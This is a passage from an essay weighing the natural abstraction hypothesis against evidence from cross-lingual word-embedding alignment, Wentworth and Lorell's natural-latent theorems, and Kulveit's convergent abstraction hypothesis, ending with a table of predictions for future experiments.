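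Wentworth and Lorell allow Alice and Bob to disagree about some observations, so the guarantee can cover some concepts and not others. This may help explain why Thompson and colleagues found closer alignment for number words, whose use varies little between corpora, than for words such as *feather*.

If Bob has microphones but no cameras, he and Alice share no observations, so the theorem doesn't apply. Snow deadens sound, so Bob might still arrive at the same latent as Alice from his recordings, but he could not learn the colour of the birds.

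Models trained on English and Finnish text are in much the same position, since their corpora share almost no sentences. If we instead treat the events the texts describe as the shared observations, the theorem requires the two corpora to imply the same probabilities for those events. Parliamentary debates and medical documents clearly don't imply the same probabilities, and Wikipedias in two languages do so only roughly.

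Two agents whose models roughly agree may still have very different natural latents. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents who model a channel that carries a million bits. One is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. By the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, their models are only about 50 bits apart, which is small for a system of this size. Yet the first agent's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, while the second agent's is empty.

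The example does not show that ordinary differences between corpora have such drastic effects. A reader of the post objected that the two agents live in very different worlds, and that slightly different training sets are probably not like this. Wentworth and Lorell also found a partial fix. If each agent builds its latent by a particular resampling procedure, the two agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the message. They proved a general bound for this procedure, but the bound weakens as the number of variables grows.

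Another of their results is more encouraging for learners with different data. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024) shows that if a latent is natural in a mixture of several distributions and stays natural when the proportions change, it must also be approximately natural in each distribution. One reader illustrated this with pictures of red cars and red apples. If the latent has to work for any mixture of the two, it can't depend on features peculiar to either, which leaves redness. Similarly, a concept that stays natural in any mixture of medical and parliamentary text should be available to a model trained on either. The theorem doesn't establish how many concepts meet this condition.

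### The argument from dictionary failure

One reply to Wentworth's 2021 post called the strong form of his hypothesis "pretty much false", on the grounds that different languages, cultures and academic fields form different abstractions even though human brains are nearly identical. The failures of dictionary induction seem to give this objection experimental support. One can set out the argument as follows:

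1. All languages describe one world.
2. If that world supplies natural abstractions, models of different languages will learn them, and their embedding spaces will have matching shapes.
3. The embedding spaces of distant languages do not match.
4. Convergence therefore depends on similar training data, and does not come from the structure of the world.

### One world but different texts

A language model is trained on texts, and people choose what to write about. Unpaired alignment of English with Spanish worked within a single domain but failed when the domains differed, even though both languages describe the same world.

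People in the same surroundings may also form different concepts because they have different tasks and tools. Another reply to Wentworth describes traditional Polynesian navigators, who sail between two islands by imagining a third and tracking its position relative to the stars. Some Western anthropologists took this third island to be a refuge for emergencies, although it might not exist. The navigators had great difficulty understanding charts drawn from above.

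Wentworth answers that a learner's needs and experience determine which abstractions it uses, but the available abstractions are the same for every learner. This is a reasonable defence, since navigators of both kinds could presumably learn the other system. It also makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a proponent can explain any missing concept by saying the model has not needed it.

For a model that learns only from text, grammar is part of the world it models. In the Spanish phrase *la casa blanca* ("the white house"), the article, noun and adjective all indicate feminine gender, so gender comes close to meeting the redundancy condition within the phrase. Spanish word vectors may therefore record gender for the same reason that they record whether a word refers to an animal. In English, *house* has no grammatical gender to record. The two vector spaces can therefore differ even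 if each model learns exactly the regularities in its data.

This example also illustrates an objection by Chan, Lang and Jenner, that what counts as a natural abstraction depends on how one divides a system into variables. In their example, two particles are always on the same side of a line, so each particle's position reveals which side both are on. That redundancy disappears if one instead describes the pair by its centre of mass and separation. With text, gender is redundant across neighbouring words but not across distant documents, whereas a document's topic is redundant across its paragraphs. Wentworth replied that the universe has a strongly preferred division because physical causes act locally, but it is less clear that a corpus has one.

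### Shared concepts without matching shapes

The claim that shared abstractions would produce matching shapes is the weakest part of the argument. Natural latents are defined by information, and the same information can be represented with different geometries. In the earlier example of four items on a line, each item's position in one model determined its position in the other, but no rotation or rescaling could make the two sets of positions match.

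A failed alignment does not necessarily mean that two models learned different concepts. Hartmann and colleagues' unpaired method failed to align two sets of English word vectors produced by different algorithms, but a seed dictionary matched nearly every word.

Words are also imperfect stand-ins for concepts. A single vector for the Spanish *dedo* has to cover both fingers and toes, but this doesn't mean that Spanish speakers, or a model that uses context, can't tell them apart. Wentworth and Lorell likewise hold that natural latents make translation possible in principle, but that learners still have the hard task of working out which words refer to which latents.

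In a comment on Wentworth's 2021 post, John Maxwell suggested separating a "useful abstraction hypothesis", in which the world allows a manageable number of good summaries, from a stronger "unique abstraction hypothesis", in which it allows only one set. If there are several good sets, two models can each learn a good one and still have representation spaces that don't match. The argument from dictionary failure is therefore stronger against uniqueness than against usefulness.

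Defenders of natural abstractions still cannot dismiss geometry altogether. Chan, Lang and Jenner observe that information theory doesn't account for how hard it is to extract information. A well-encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but is useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. When people say that two learners share an abstraction, they usually mean that translating between them is fairly easy, and that ease is largely why the hypothesis matters for alignment. If the only map between two models were too complicated to use, the information they shared would be of no practical help. Wentworth agreed that this gap in the theory was important and said he was working on it.

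A simple map between representations therefore supports convergence in the useful sense. The absence of a rotation is much weaker evidence against convergence, because a moderately flexible map might still work.

### A failed search or a real mismatch

A useful map usually exists between the representation spaces of distant languages, so the claim that these spaces do not match is mostly false in that sense. For word vectors, researchers often found a map by using a few hundred known translations or a better search. For the language models that Zhou and colleagues tested, a single rotation matched most sentences to their translations.

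The claim is more plausible if it means that distant languages match less well. Thai and Basque aligned less well than other languages even with seeds, although poor vectors may explain part of this.

The argument's conclusion is partly right, because convergence does depend on the amount and subject matter of the data. But the structure of the world may still play a part. Two photographs of a house match only if both cameras point at it, but they match because of the house. Separating the two explanations would require learners that agree about the same part of the world but differ in most other respects.

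### Why human languages are an easy case

People who speak different languages live on the same planet and have the same senses, similar bodies and many of the same needs, so translation between their languages tests convergence under favourable conditions. Chan, Lang and Jenner argue that similarities between human minds are only weak evidence that all minds converge, and that psychology may be more useful for finding evidence against universal abstractions.

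The same reasoning applies to embeddings. A successful map between English and Finnish may reflect what people have in common, so it is weak evidence about a learner with a different body or no body. A proven difference in concepts between the two languages would be more informative, because learners less alike than English and Finnish speakers would presumably differ at least as much. The remaining gaps for Basque and Thai would be evidence of this kind if researchers could rule out poor vectors as the cause.

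The experiments also involved few kinds of learner, while Wentworth's claim is about a wide variety of them. The word-vector studies usually applied the same algorithm to both languages, and the nine models that Zhou and colleagues studied most closely all had the same design. When researchers did vary the algorithm or the objective, the geometry often changed more than it did between related languages.

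### The convergent abstraction hypothesis

Kulveit (2026), in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, accepts that learners often arrive at the same abstractions but explains it differently. Sharks, dolphins and ichthyosaurs evolved similar shapes from very different ancestors because they all had to swim fast. That shape also depends on having a backbone. Squid and octopuses, which hunt in the same water without one, have very different shapes. Kulveit similarly expects learners to converge on the same abstractions when they have similar data, pressures and goals and few workable solutions, and thinks they may diverge if any of these conditions changes.

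Some of the pressures are nearly universal, because every learner has limited resources and benefits from compressing its data. Describing an apple exactly, atom by atom, would take about 10²⁵ numbers, but treating it as a single object often takes only a few, such as its position and momentum. Kulveit therefore expects even aliens to discover objects and arithmetic. He would also expect them to have concepts of things like liquids and containers if they lived at a similar scale to ours, and of things like money and promises if they studied human data.

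On this view, translation between English and Finnish should work fairly well because the writers and the training procedures have so much in common, but successful translation would not show that the shared concepts are features of the world. Kulveit mainly criticizes the natural abstraction hypothesis for combining a claim about the world with a claim about learners. Evidence that similar learners converge is direct support only for the claim about learners. Landau and Keren object to the metaphysical reading of the Platonic hypothesis on similar grounds.

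### Apples, toasters and elephants

Kulveit's main example comes from work on image classifiers by Fort and colleagues. An ordinary classifier agrees with people on most photographs of apples, but a deliberately chosen change to the pixels that people barely notice can make it classify an apple as a toaster. Kulveit infers that the classifier's concept of an apple only partly overlapped with the human one, and that ordinary photographs did not reveal the difference.

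Fort and colleagues then trained classifiers on several copies of each image at different resolutions, and required the classification to be consistent across them. These classifiers were much harder to fool, and the changes that still fooled them made sense to people. For example, an image of an elephant was altered to be classified as a dinosaur by colouring the elephant green and adding spikes. Kulveit concludes that learners trained on internet images converge on human-like visual concepts, provided that the architecture imposes some constraint of this kind.

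The example is good evidence that agreement on ordinary inputs can hide large differences, but weaker evidence against natural abstractions. Requiring the same answer at every resolution resembles the redundancy condition, in which each observation alone must reveal the latent. A defender of Wentworth's view could therefore say that the ordinary classifier had not learned the natural abstraction and that the added constraint helped it do so, but would still have to explain why ordinary training did not find the abstraction.

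None of the alignment experiments on language models included this kind of test. They used ordinary sentences, so they cannot distinguish a shared concept from two concepts that merely overlap on ordinary text.

### Replies to Kulveit

Several readers doubted that the two hypotheses differ. One argued that the pressures behind natural abstractions are nearly universal, since every learner needs to predict well and use its resources efficiently. This reader thought that if convergence required learners to share more than these pressures, the hypothesis would be too weak to be interesting. The same reader expected learners with different senses to share many abstractions, though each might have a few of its own.

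Another reply, in a later copy of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, compares the two hypotheses to convergent wings and the physics of flight. It argues that these are two sides of one phenomenon, since wings evolved repeatedly because physical laws limit how flight can work. That is fair for wings, but Kulveit's squid example shows that the same physics can allow several designs, and that a species' history helps determine which one it has. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many good solutions the world allows, which also determines whether a useful abstraction is unique.

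In a third exchange, which bears directly on embeddings, one reader objected that natural abstractions require a privileged way to measure similarity. Colours that cluster tightly when described by red, green and blue components may not do so when described by hue, saturation and lightness. Another reader answered that information theory doesn't require clusters. He generated dots from two overlapping sources and distorted the picture until no clusters were visible, yet one could still infer with fair accuracy which source each dot came from. If this is the right way to think about concepts, then CKA, neighbour overlap and the fit of a rotation can all miss a concept that two models share.

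Some people believe Claude Opus 3, a language model made by Anthropic, learned a general and perhaps natural abstraction of goodness. Kulveit thinks that if they are right, it would be safer to give such systems more control. If the model's concept only overlaps with the human one, strong optimisation could exploit the differences, as with the apple and the toaster. He does not know which is true. One defender of natural abstractions guessed that the human concept of good is not among them. The dictionary experiments do little to answer this question, because they test how words correspond in ordinary use.

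### Whether vec2vec counts as evidence

When a reader of an online forum asked Wentworth whether vec2vec's success with English text embedders was evidence for natural abstractions, he replied that the right way to think of it was "it's probably irrelevant". He said that by default he assumes machine learning researchers "Are Not Measuring What They Think They Are Measuring", though he allowed that the result might make the hypothesis slightly more probable in a technical sense.

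The embedders' training data probably overlapped, which is one specific reason for caution about vec2vec, but Wentworth replies with a general policy and does not identify a flaw in the experiment. "Irrelevant" also seems too strong, because the translated vectors kept enough meaning to identify the topics of tweets.

His scepticism should apply equally to failures. If a successful unpaired alignment is almost no evidence of shared concepts, an unsuccessful one can't be much evidence against them. His scepticism is also hard to reconcile with "Natural Latents", in which he and Lorell cite Huh and colleagues, along with the practice of merging separately trained networks, as evidence that modern networks largely converge.

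A result for English and another language should be more persuasive, though shared subjects and human interests could still explain a success. Landau and Keren suggest another improvement, examining what a representation does in a model's processing as well as how closely two spaces match. Zhou and colleagues came closer to this when they moved facts from an English model into a German one.

### What each side should predict

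Many further experiments on languages would not distinguish between the two hypotheses, because both predict success when learners have much in common. The table lists what each predicts for some cases that would extend the present evidence.

| Case | Natural abstractions | Convergent abstractions |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired alignment of sentence models for distant languages, with ample text on the same subjects | Shared concepts, with some mismatch from grammar | Much the same, because the writers and training are similar |
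| Models of one language with very different architectures and objectives | The same main concepts, perhaps in different layouts | Some different concepts, depending on the pressures |
| Learners with different senses that observe the same scenes | Shared concepts wherever both senses carry the relevant information | Shared basic objects, but more concepts specific to each sense |
| A few examples of something absent from one model's training data | Quick learning of the same concept | Success that depends on the concepts the model already has |
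| Inputs chosen to be extreme examples of a concept | Continued agreement | Disagreement, unless the models share the right constraints |

Extreme inputs would probably distinguish the hypotheses best, because the predictions differ there even for models that agree on ordinary text. Researchers could take an English model and a Finnish model, fit a map between them using known translations, and search a large collection of real English sentences for those the English model associates most strongly with a concept such as danger. People could then translate these sentences into Finnish, and the researchers could check whether the Finnish model associates them with danger as strongly. Using real sentences would avoid the meaningless strings that an unrestricted search might produce, but it would be a weaker test than the changes that turned an apple into a toaster. If the models agreed, that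 would be good evidence that their similarity extends beyond typical sentences. Disagreement would be harder to interpret, because a poor map or a poor model could also cause it, so the researchers would need to run the same test on two English models first.
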